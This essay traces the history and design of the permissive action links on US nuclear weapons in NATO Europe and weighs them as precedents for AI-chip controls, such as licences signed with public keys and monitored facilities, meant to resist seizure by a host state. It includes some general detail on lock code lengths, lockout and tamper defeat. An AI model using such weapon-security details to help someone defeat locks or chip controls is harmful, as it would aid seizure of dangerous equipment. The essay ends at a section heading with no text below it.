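# Nuclear weapon locks and NATO nuclear sharing as precedents for AI chips that a host state cannot seize and use

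## Weapons and chips kept on another state's territory

Under nuclear sharing, the United States stores nuclear weapons in allied NATO countries, some of them for delivery by allied aircraft, but keeps custody (physical possession and guarding) in peacetime. Since the 1960s it has also fitted these weapons with permissive action links (PALs), devices that prevent arming or launch until someone enters the right code. An ally can therefore have an American bomb on its soil and an aircraft to carry it, but still be unable to set it off. Some writers on AI governance propose a seemingly similar arrangement for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The chips would stay in the country where they are located but need permission from elsewhere to operate. In both cases the host state, where the equipment is kept, controls the surrounding territory, including the police, army, roads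 and power lines.

### The bombs in Europe

The United States owns the nuclear bombs it keeps at European bases. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbade the US government to transfer a complete nuclear weapon to another country, so American personnel were to keep custody of the shared weapons until the president released them in war. According to Defence Blog's *Pentagon maintains a stockpile of nearly 150 nuclear bombs at European bases*, US Air Force personnel still control the bombs under normal circumstances, and their use in war requires the president's authorisation.

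Some NATO allies both store American nuclear bombs and supply aircraft that could drop them, according to *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for Congress (Woolf 2016). Germany, for example, has an estimated 10 to 20 bombs at Büchel air base, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. German Tornado jets would carry them, and Germany is buying 35 American F-35s. Turkey is the exception because, by Woolf's account, in 2016 it had no nuclear-capable aircraft of its own. It also did not let the United States base any at Incirlik, where the bombs were stored, so in a crisis aircraft would have had to fly in to collect them.

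The United States classifies the number of nuclear weapons it keeps in Europe, so published figures are outside estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the peak at more than seven thousand, in the 1970s. The best current estimate, from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated to 2026), is 100 to 120 B61 bombs at six or seven bases in five or six countries. The safest count seems to be five hosts (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey) and a probable sixth, Britain. The Aviationist (2026) already lists Britain as a host, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, write that it "will become" one and describe the upgraded vaults at the Lakenheath air base as preparation for possible contingency storage.

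The list may grow. In June 2026 The Aviationist, citing the *Financial Times*, reported talks between the United States and allies, particularly Poland and the Baltic states, about letting more countries host aircraft that can deliver the bombs. Polish officials have said for some years that they would like to host the weapons themselves.

During the Cold War, host states had little written say in the use of nuclear weapons based on their soil. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO would have decided on nuclear use, the alliance deliberately kept the procedure vague. The allies wanted a voice, but the United States would not give each of fifteen members a veto. *No Annihilation Without Representation* finds that it worried most about a delay during a Soviet surprise attack. Britain did better than most, with an understanding that the president and prime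 minister would decide jointly before American nuclear forces struck from British bases. In 1962 the United States also agreed to consult NATO's council about nuclear use anywhere in the world, if time permitted. These were political promises, and none of them gave a host the means to make an American bomb work.

### Why chips might end up in a few monitored buildings

No international agreement yet puts AI chips in a comparable position. The idea comes from proposals to limit the most dangerous AI development. It starts from the argument, made in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), that computing capacity, or compute, is the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count and that a supplier can withhold, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones.

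*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest design. Its four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The coalition would also have to approve and monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP. So that compliance could be checked, any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where the owner has declared the chips and inspectors watch them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

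The limit is sixteen chips because a cluster that small, unlike a large data centre, cannot do much training before anyone notices. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed, so sixteen would need roughly two years of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁴ operations, while ten thousand would need about 28 hours. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, so both would take two or three times as long.

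Scher and colleagues do not yet trust remote methods of monitoring chips, so they say inspectors would probably need continuing physical access at first. An owner could decline to install the software that reports on a chip, and inspectors could do nothing about it if they did not know where the chip was. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only the one by Scher and colleagues gathers chips into monitored facilities. Four of the eight include some kind of hardware kill-switch, and three require chips to have a licence to run.

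Gathering the chips makes it harder to cheat in secret, but it also puts a great deal of computing capacity in known buildings, each under the jurisdiction of a government that can order the inspectors out. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on diplomacy and sanctions, then on harsher measures to disrupt the work. They also worry that breakout time, the time between a state deciding to violate the agreement and building what it prohibits, may be too short as long as the chips exist. A state that first had to rebuild the chip industry might need a decade or more.

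Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident. They expect monitoring to be technically sufficient because, in the worst case, a facility's operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. That holds as long as the operator follows the agreement, but if the host's soldiers occupy the control room, the host controls the power. They treat sovereignty as outside their scope, which is reasonable for a technical taxonomy but leaves the case of a hostile host unexamined.

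In nuclear sharing, the host and the releasing authority (the party whose code or signed licence is needed before the equipment will work) are different states. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each large training run in writing, and most frontier AI development happens in those two countries. The likeliest hosts of the biggest facilities would therefore each hold half of the authority to release them, so a lock would have to withstand seizure by a state that can legitimately give one of the two required approvals.

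### Possession, use and time

A defender can deny possession, use and time to anyone who tries to seize equipment. Woolf's description of Incirlik includes all three. Fences, underground vaults and American guards deny possession, and PALs deny use to someone who has got past the guards. According to Woolf, the protections as a whole are meant to delay an intruder while security forces defeat the threat and restore control.

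Delaying a thief is useful only if forces are coming to recover the weapon. Woolf thought a successful theft extremely unlikely, partly because the thieves would have to defeat the protections while American and NATO forces used every means, including deadly force, to get the weapon back. This argument is persuasive for a small group of intruders, but less so for a host government whose army surrounds the base, since the rescuers would have to fight their way across the host's territory. The lock would then have to hold until the negotiations or the war ended.

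A host state could seize chips more easily than it could seize the bombs. American troops guard the bombs, whereas a monitored chip facility would have inspectors, who could report a takeover but not resist it. The host would effectively possess the chips from the first day, so the defence would have to rely on preventing or delaying their use.

Weapons and chips also differ in how quickly they do harm. A nuclear weapon does its harm in an instant, so a defender who recovers it unused has lost nothing. A seized data centre does harm gradually, as it computes, so a lock that holds for some weeks denies the seizer those weeks of computing. But recovering the data centre may come too late to matter if the host has already finished training a model. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone with the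 weights and moderate expertise can skip the expensive training. The host could therefore copy the file, hand back the building and keep the model.

Denying use of a chip relies on public-key signatures, which are widely used in internet security. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that is published. A fixed calculation on a message and the private key produces a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has been changed. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key, or to work out the private key from the public one. In a chip licence, the message permits a particular chip to do a set amount of work or to run until a set date. The chip needs only the public key to check the licence,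 so the private key can be kept on another continent, and a seizer who takes the chip apart will find nothing that makes it possible to write a new licence. The mathematics cannot protect the circuit that does the checking, which the seizer holds along with the rest of the chip.

### Who has compared the locks with the chips

Secondary summaries treat the comparison between PALs and chip controls as a common one. The original papers give it very little room.

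*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened module on every data-centre AI chip that would block the chip from operating without valid software and, where the rules require one, a current licence. The module would function much like a weapon lock, but the precedents in the report's executive summary come from commercial technology: iPhones that refuse unauthorised apps, Google's checks on its own servers, and hardware that stops cheating in video games. The summary mentions nuclear governance only in citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as an example of slow and complex machinery. It also acknowledges that commercial versions of these protections do not typically aim to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. A host state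 that had seized the chips would be such an attacker.

Sastry and colleagues made the comparison explicit a month later, in a single paragraph. They were discussing a scheme in which a large training run could start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, each with something like a vote or a veto. They acknowledged that this might look drastic and cited PALs as a precedent, describing them as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a weapon. The benefits they had in mind were protection against error and malice, and clearer accountability. They called the whole proposal speculative and fit only for extreme scenarios, and warned that every veto holder would gain enormous power.

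This description of the device is a little imprecise. A PAL checks for a code. How many people it takes to obtain and enter that code depends mostly on procedure, and the rule that no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon is separate from the lock. The paragraph still supports a narrower point, that states have accepted technical limits on who can activate their most dangerous equipment.

Other writers on chips draw on different parts of nuclear history. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks whether inspectors could verify an AI treaty and concludes that, with certain preparations, the main difficulties would be no worse than ones already managed in nuclear arms control. Sastry and colleagues also include an appendix comparing chips with uranium, likening a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and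 Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken advanced chips to fissile material and suggest that chips could lock themselves after tampering and require periodic authorisation. They claim only that such measures would reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver.

Smuggling is the usual concern in this literature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends licences for chips exported to countries with a high risk of theft or onward sale, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a diverted chip is of no use if the other party withholds its signed certificate. Unlike a smuggler, who has to move the chips, hide them and find a buyer, a host government can leave them where they are, with the power and cooling already connected, and assign its best engineers to work on the lock. Fear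 of seizure by a host was among the reasons for the American order of 1962 that put PALs on weapons in Europe, but the one paragraph that names PALs as a model for chips does not mention it.

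## Why the United States ordered locks for its weapons in Europe, 1960 to 1962

The 1962 order grew out of a dispute in Washington over whether the United States really had custody of the weapons it had sent to its allies. In 1958, Eisenhower administration officials seeking permission from Congress for closer nuclear cooperation with NATO countries testified that no complete weapon or nuclear component would leave the custody of American forces. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, passed that assurance on to the House and Senate, but by early 1960 the committee's members doubted it. Its executive director, James Ramey, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Defense Department had arranged to put American warheads on allied-owned Thor and Jupiter missiles and had not officially told the committee until it asked.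 Launching one of these missiles took two keys, one of them held by an American officer, which in Ramey's view gave the United States joint custody at most.

### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960 a subcommittee that included Representative Chet Holifield inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Holifield later described the trip to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed meeting. According to the transcript, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), he said that American custody satisfied the law on paper, but that for practical purposes the allies had the weapons and the United States had only "token custody". The committee worried particularly about allied aircraft on quick reaction alert, which stood on the runway with American bombs aboard. Holifield said that in those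 cases the Defense Department had handed over both possession and security of the weapon.

State Department officials who read the subcommittee's report suspected that its members had gone to Europe looking for loose custody. But the arrangement for the alert aircraft was not in dispute, and the administration defended it as a military necessity because an aircraft could not take off armed within minutes if its bomb was locked in a vault.

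Holifield thought the risk was greatest in countries with unstable governments or strong Communist infiltration. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was advising the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control, kept by Americans, to protect against seizure of the weapons, or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". So the device was originally meant to stop mutineers or coup plotters in an allied country at least as much as the country's government.

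Holifield cited France as an example when he met Lemnitzer in September 1962. Gunmen had recently fired seven bullets through President de Gaulle's car, and Holifield believed that de Gaulle was holding the country together largely through personal prestige. Nobody knew who would succeed him, so Holifield wanted any nuclear agreement with France to account for the possibility that Washington might not trust the next leader.

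Besides a lock, the subcommittee wanted American vehicles always at hand to evacuate warheads in an emergency, and American means of destroying them if evacuation failed. Both measures depended on Americans at the site still being free to act. The subcommittee also opposed the Jupiter sites planned for Turkey, partly because it considered the country politically unstable.

A member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, had travelled with the party. Holifield recalled that the laboratories started on the device almost as soon as everyone got home. Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed a coded electromechanical lock and by May 1962 had working prototypes nearly ready for production.

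### Kennedy stops the shipments

About 500 warheads for allied forces were in Europe when President Kennedy took office in January 1961. After Kennedy read the subcommittee's report, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, held up further shipments until plans to install locks were being developed, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Kennedy also wondered whether the existing arrangements were legal. In April he issued a directive on securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use (Federation of American Scientists, *NSAM List*).

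The Pentagon was divided over whether its weapons needed locks. In July 1961 John Pender, a State Department lawyer, reviewed two Pentagon papers. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), an OpEdNews reprint of a text by the archive's historians, summarises both. In one, Marvin Stern, a defence research official, proposed mechanical and electronic interlocks, though he thought the electronic kind was years away. In the other, the Joint Chiefs of Staff found the existing custody and security arrangements satisfactory. Pender was most disturbed by the impression that units in the field would use their weapons in a conflict when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

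Pender also doubted that an interlock would do much for custody. It could not prevent anyone from seizing a weapon, so it might not satisfy a committee whose complaint was about possession. He conceded that it would probably remove the main motive for seizure. That seems right for someone who wants to fire the weapon and believes the lock will hold. It is less persuasive for someone who wants to study the weapon's design or bargain with Washington over its return, because a locked weapon is almost as useful for those purposes as an unlocked one.

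The Berlin crisis made the question urgent. On 31 August 1961 Kennedy asked a task force under General Earle Partridge for a rapid study of control over the weapons in Europe. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, summarised its preliminary findings that October in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. The task force judged the weapons meant for American forces adequately safe from seizure, but recommended stronger custodial procedures for those meant for allied units. It discussed the lock under a separate heading, as a way to prevent troops from firing without authority, and urged the government to speed up its production. The task force therefore relied mainly on guards and procedures to prevent seizure, although Agnew had proposed the lock for that purpose.

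The report had only one sentence on where to keep the weapons, and it approved the deployments of General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe. Someone had inserted the sentence after the first draft left the question out, and members of the task force admitted that they had not focused on it during their trip. Rusk thought the question deserved more study. Norstad himself had spoken of keeping nuclear weapons away from front-line units, which might fire them to avoid losing them to the enemy. Fear of seizure could therefore cause unauthorised use, and a lock would help prevent this only if the unit did not already have the code.

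### More warheads before any locks

By the spring of 1962 the administration had decided to resume the shipments. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, explained the decision to the committee's senior members on 1 May. The Pentagon had proposed to send about 1,000 more warheads, which would bring the number for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July. The United States had already sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed to carry these warheads. Gilpatric conceded that the government had done things in the wrong order, but said that withholding the warheads would invite charges of bad faith.

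Kennedy attached the conditions that the government give top priority to installing locks, first on the Jupiters and then on other weapons, and that it send no warheads for Turkish strike aircraft for the time being. In reply to Holifield, Gilpatric confirmed that the shipments would go ahead before any locks were installed. The prospect of locks thus helped make wider dispersal acceptable, but the number of warheads assigned to allied forces would roughly triple in the meantime.

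Senator Henry Jackson objected that nuclear sharing amounted to proliferation. He accepted that the government had to supply warheads for missiles already in place, but he asked why allied aircraft could not carry conventional bombs and leave the nuclear ones to American planes. Bundy replied that this would hurt NATO, and that the alliance might break up into national nuclear forces. Keeping the weapons out of allied hands altogether would have been simpler, and Bundy's argument helps explain why Washington wanted locks instead.

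### Wiesner's four objectives

On 29 May 1962, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reported on the technical options. His memorandum accompanies the presidential order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four objectives that a "permissive link", the early name for a PAL, might serve, each technically harder to achieve than the one before.

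1. Safeguarding a weapon against one psychotic individual. Existing measures already did this at least in part, and Wiesner expected the locks to add further, probably decisive, protection.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control. Wiesner left this question aside as beyond a technical review.
3. Preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority during high tension or combat. He thought the available locks would certainly deter this.
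4. Ensuring that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force. Wiesner wrote that no lock could fully achieve this without further development. The weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner did not explain why the fourth is so much harder than the third, but time and resources probably account for most of the difference. Soldiers who want to fire without orders in the middle of a battle have little of either, while a foreign power could work on a captured weapon for months unless the weapon destroyed itself first.

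The United States therefore ordered the locks knowing they did not fully solve the problem Agnew had suggested them for. Wiesner recommended aggressive research into self-destruction. Kennedy's order included an urgent programme on more advanced devices but did not name self-destruction.

The available equipment also did not suit every weapon. Bombs that Sandia could not easily refit would get simpler combination locks for the time being, and some short-range weapons would rely on safe storage of a part needed to arm them. Wiesner's programme had nothing for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile that posed a particular problem because it was so small and likely to be so close to the front.

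### Five programmes, and the choice of the widest

Wiesner asked the Atomic Energy Commission for estimates of five crash programmes. The table, taken from the White House papers, gives each programme's coverage, total cost and expected completion.

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Total cost | Installation complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick reaction alert (four per squadron) | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
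| 2 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including the British ones | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| 4 | Alternative 3, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems in Britain | About $15 million | March 1964 |
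| 5 | Alternative 4, plus American weapons in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the fifth alternative, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. More than half of its cost was for weapons assigned to American forces. Some of these were also on allied soil, where a host might conceivably have seized them. But fear of seizure by a host cannot explain the last step, from the fourth alternative to the fifth. That step cost about $8 million and covered weapons in Britain, the ally the committee trusted most, and on American carriers, which no host state controlled.

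Kennedy gave no reason in the order. Wiesner had told him that the cost was relatively small and that he could decide on policy grounds alone. Holifield gave the nearest thing to an official rationale when he told Lemnitzer that officials from the White House, State Department and Pentagon had argued for uniformity in nuclear arrangements. They had recently decided not to give allied alert aircraft two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs), and had then also removed such weapons from American alert aircraft. Bundy had similarly said in May that NATO forces with the same missions should have the same kinds of weapons, though he allowed that the principle was not absolute. If only the allies' weapons had carried locks, the allies could reasonably have concluded that Washington distrusted them in particular.

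Control over American troops explains why the order covered the carriers better than uniformity does, since no allied force had custody of weapons there. Wiesner's third objective explicitly included American forces, and Pender had feared that field units would not wait for the president. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state who advised Kennedy on NATO, had argued that weak safeguards would make it harder to keep a conventional war from escalating automatically into a nuclear one. The most likely explanation is that Kennedy wanted tighter control of all nuclear weapons around Europe, and that treating everyone alike also made the locks easier to present to the allies.

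### Objections from the military and from Congress

The committee that had first asked for locks thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield said it had wanted protection against sabotage and espionage where American weapons stood among foreign forces, and that it saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships. The members also wanted operational experience with the locks before the government put them on all the weapons. They were considering a request for $23.3 million, nearly the full cost of the fifth alternative.

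Lemnitzer agreed with Holifield. He accepted that locks could be useful in certain areas, but doubted that they belonged on weapons strictly in American custody. He was mainly worried about readiness, because communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war and American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield had reason to take this seriously, because the inspectors had found that staff at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

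Others worried that hastily built locks would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the equipment was simple and that, as he understood it, people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. He treated delivering the codes as a separate problem of communication and management. He argued that any form of central control already required a way to send an order to fire, and that the same channel could carry the code. If necessary, headquarters could also release the code to the American custodian with the unit, making the weapons as ready to use as they were before the locks.

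That last reply meets the objection about readiness, but Wiesner acknowledged that releasing the code would also return control to what it had been before the lock. The lock would then add little protection against a host that captured both the base and the custodian. A government would be most tempted to release codes in a crisis, when seizure might also be most likely. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) later stated that quick reaction and swift release were by no means compatible with the requirements of safety.

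Locks on American weapons also implied that American officers might fire without orders. The Joint Chiefs did not accept that existing controls were inadequate. In Pender's reading, their 1961 paper showed that they were suspicious of anything that might make it possible to circumvent the established chain of command. In September 1962 their staff still told Bundy in a briefing that careful administrative and physical safeguards ensured that no one could use the weapons until the president authorised it. The White House responded by installing the locks anyway and improving communications. According to the scripts sent by Lemnitzer (1962), in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a study of the communications links to every nuclear site in Europe. The American command there was also to send unannounced practice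 release messages down the chain and report the results.

### What the allies wanted, and when the locks came

The Italian government, by contrast, wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. An American-held code could stop Italian forces from firing a weapon without American consent, but it would not have let Italy stop the Americans from firing one. A second code held by Italy might have done so, but none of Wiesner's five alternatives included one.

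Much of the discussion in Washington was about how officials expected the allies to react. Bundy feared that if the United States withdrew its promise of warheads, Europeans would accuse it of failing to defend them. At the May briefing, officials were also reluctant to publicise how custody of the alert aircraft worked, at least until the locks had made American custody more effective.

Installing the locks took longer than the term "crash programme" might suggest. In May 1962 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that work on the Jupiters could start that summer. But by the September briefing the Joint Chiefs had only submitted a schedule for installation to begin in October, and McNamara was still considering it before sending his recommendations to Kennedy, so the work cannot have been complete by then. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest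 National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) raised the programme's priority the following March, which suggests that the work was still unfinished. Wiesner estimated that the full programme would be complete in August 1964, more than two years after the order. The Cuban missile crisis came only four months after the order.

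## How the locks and their codes work

The switch that became the first PAL began as protection against accidents. Around 1960, Sandia was adding environmental sensing devices to warheads. These devices keep the arming circuits open until they detect the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile in flight. But troops put a demolition munition in place on the ground, so it never goes through anything so distinctive. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts that a Sandia engineer named Donald Wilkes had invented a switch that could protect these munitions. It sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. This code was meant to be a signal that no accident would produce, rather than a secret.

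Two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described such components to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960, the year Agnew joined the congressional tour of Europe. Sandia therefore already had the main component when the laboratories started work on a lock.

### Accidents and unauthorised people

Safety devices and locks are both switches that normally stand open in a weapon's arming circuits, but safety devices are meant to prevent accidents rather than unauthorized use. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell from it. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. According to the National Security Archive (2022), it did not detonate because one switch was in the "safe" position. That switch would not have stopped someone who wanted to arm the bomb and was trained to do it.

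Later weapons have a more elaborate safety switch that closes only for a specific pattern of 24 bits, one of about 16.8 million possible patterns. The pattern is unclassified, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a computer-security researcher's study of the public record. Engineers chose it because no conceivable fire or crash would generate it, and publishing it does not make an accident any more likely to do so. A PAL code has to be secret because a thief could look up a published code and use it.

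Sandia kept the two kinds of switch physically separate and had different departments develop them. Stevens explains that they need to close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. A lock switch should close soon after the order to use the weapon arrives, so that the crew is ready in time. A single switch could not do both jobs well. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a military manual, calls safety and use control "inseparable", meaning that assessors should check that a design for one also satisfies the other, which separate switches can do.

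Once the custodians have entered the code, the lock no longer protects against a person who takes the weapon, unless someone has relocked it first. The safety devices still protect against accidents.

### What outsiders know about the design

The details of PALs are classified. The Department of Defense says publicly that a PAL must receive a code before the circuits that prepare the weapon for arming will work. Stevens confirms that the lock interrupts the arming circuits. Much of the rest is inference. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, concludes that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work.

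Bellovin infers two principles, partly from the better-documented safety devices. The lock must interrupt a path that every weapon of its type needs to detonate. The lock also must not contain the secret needed to arm the weapon, so that a captor cannot learn it by taking the lock apart.

A lock has to recognise the right code somehow, so it is not obvious how it could meet the second requirement. In an ordinary combination lock, the position of the wheels is the secret. A chip could check a signed licence with a public key that cannot be used to write new licences, but Bellovin thinks it improbable that PALs work this way. Their codes are 6 or 12 digits long, and no known public-key system is secure with keys that short. He also considers whether the code might decrypt information that the weapon needs in order to fire, such as the timing of its detonation. The lock would then not need a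 stored copy of the code for comparison. However, Bellovin found no published evidence for encrypted timing and doubts that it would be practical in most designs.

PALs may have a historical link to the signatures proposed for chips. Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency (NSA), said at an event marking the retirement of Sandia cryptographer Gus Simmons that Kennedy's 1962 order had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Simmons agreed. Bellovin read the declassified parts of the order and its supporting memorandum and found no explicit mention of the idea. He guesses that the NSA needed a way to prove that an arming code was genuine and invented digital signatures for that purpose. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the United States never deployed it.

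### Wrong codes, tampering and disablement

A short code is adequate only if the lock limits guesses, as a bank does with four-digit PINs. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, a six-digit code a million and a twelve-digit code a trillion. The number of tries a weapon's lock allows before lockout, when it stops accepting codes, is not public. If it were ten, someone trying codes at random would have one chance in 1,000 of guessing a four-digit code, one in 100,000 for six digits and one in 100 billion for twelve.

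In recent models, entering too many wrong codes also disables the weapon, permanently according to Bellovin. The Department of Defense lists two further protections that some warheads have in addition to a PAL. Command disablement lets the custodians disable critical components, and active protection disables them automatically when the warhead's sensors detect tampering. Active protection is close to what Wiesner said in 1962 that a lock would need to withstand seizure by a foreign power. The Livermore weapons laboratory had begun work on the idea in 1961, and by 1964 its scientists had shown that it would work.

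It is unclear how long this would delay someone who seized a weapon. Bellovin thinks early PALs could be bypassed, though with difficulty, and that the newest apparently cannot be. The Department of Defense says more cautiously that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. The cautious wording seems the better guide to seizure by a government. A disabled weapon is unusable until a specialised plant rebuilds it, but the seizer still has the parts, and a state with its own weapons industry could do more with them than mutineers could.

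### From combination locks to twelve digits

Unofficial accounts sort the locks into the six types below. The last column compares them with an official description, the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975). The catalogue date may be slightly too early, because the text refers to the Department of Energy, which did not exist until 1977.

| Type | Code length | What it added | Official description from the 1970s |
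|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits at first, later 4 or 5 | Blocked a circuit, a compartment or access to the controls; in some later versions two people each knew half the combination | 5 digits |
| Category A | 4 digits | A coded electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews operated with portable equipment | Agrees: one 4-digit code, on the Pershing missile |
| Category B | 4 digits | Control from an aircraft cockpit; later versions limited wrong tries | Agrees on the code and the cockpit control; does not mention limited tries |
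| Category C | 6 digits | Lockout as a standard feature | Not listed |
| Category D | 6 digits | Different codes for different groups of weapons, and codes for training or disablement | Agrees on the length and on multiple codes: six unlock codes, any of which works |
| Category F | 12 digits | A much longer code, with disablement after repeated wrong entries | Not listed |

The official description supports the unofficial accounts of categories A, B and D. It cannot confirm category F, which probably came later. Category C is doubtful because most references omit it, and it may have been only a later version of category B. The published lists have no category E.

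Category D made the biggest difference to political control because its locks accept several unlock codes. A headquarters can assign different codes to different groups of weapons and release one group while the others stay locked. Engineers first designed the lock for the Lance, a battlefield missile, and it also worked with aircraft controls. Accepting six codes makes a lucky guess six times as likely, raising the chance in the example above from one in 100,000 to about one in 17,000. That added risk seems small compared with the benefit of releasing weapons selectively.

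According to the official description, the simplest locks were five-digit mechanical ones, which protected nuclear artillery shells, demolition munitions, Honest John rockets and Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles. Many of these were small weapons for use on or near the battlefield, where an enemy or a mutinous unit would have had the best chance of capturing one.

### Who holds the codes

The card that accompanies the president has codes that prove his identity, not codes that unlock nuclear weapons. This limited the damage when Jimmy Carter's card once went to the cleaners, an incident Bellovin mentions. Bruce Blair, a former Air Force launch officer, explained on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) that military commands hold the codes that unlock missiles. The commands spread these codes widely among commanders so that an attack on the top headquarters could not prevent a launch.

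Storing the codes in more places makes it easier to fire after a surprise attack, but it also gives anyone trying to seize the weapons more places to look for the codes. Encryption reduces that risk. According to Bellovin, air bases keep PAL codes in encrypted form, and he suggests that the message authorising nuclear use could include the decryption key. If that is right, a host that captured a base and its safe could not read the codes until Washington sent the message.

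An order to use weapons assigned to allied forces must arrive through two channels. According to the Department of Defense, NATO commanders authorise the allied unit to carry out its mission, and American commanders separately authorise the American custodial unit to hand over the weapon. The custodians hand it over only after receiving a valid order through both channels. A host government can give orders to its own pilots, but it cannot authorise the custodians to release the weapon.

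Accounts differ on whether the lock itself requires two people to open it. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, says that two different codes must be entered at the same time or nearly so, which would prevent one person from arming a weapon alone. The official description from the 1970s mentions only one code for categories A and B. The two-person requirement may have come from splitting a code between two people, or it may apply only to newer models.

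Custodians also change the codes regularly, so that a stolen code soon becomes useless. This can be slow. For US Minuteman missiles, a team has to visit each launch site, which can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*. Changing the codes also requires access to the weapon, so the custodians could not do it after a seizure. The codes in force that day would have to stay secret for as long as the host kept the weapons, whereas a chip licence could simply expire.

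The government sent Cotter and Smith to Europe to work with American officers there on the first system for managing and releasing PAL codes in Europe. The engineers who replaced them had to deal with unreliable batteries and chargers in the PAL equipment, so the critics who had worried about hastily built locks were partly right. Stevens writes that the military's resentment was extreme, partly because some thought civilians had forced the locks on them. The engineers eased some of this resentment by helping military personnel with problems on the spot and reporting back to Sandia so that it could change the design.

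The United States introduced the present system, the Code Management System, in Europe on 30 November 2001. Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of Sandia National Laboratories, describes equipment at headquarters and bases that custodians use to recode, unlock, lock and manage weapons. The main security improvement, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2002), is that they can recode weapons "in a fully encrypted manner". Presumably the people at the base no longer need to see the code they are loading. If so, a host could capture the entire custodial unit without finding anyone who knew the code.

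### Guards, vaults and emergency destruction

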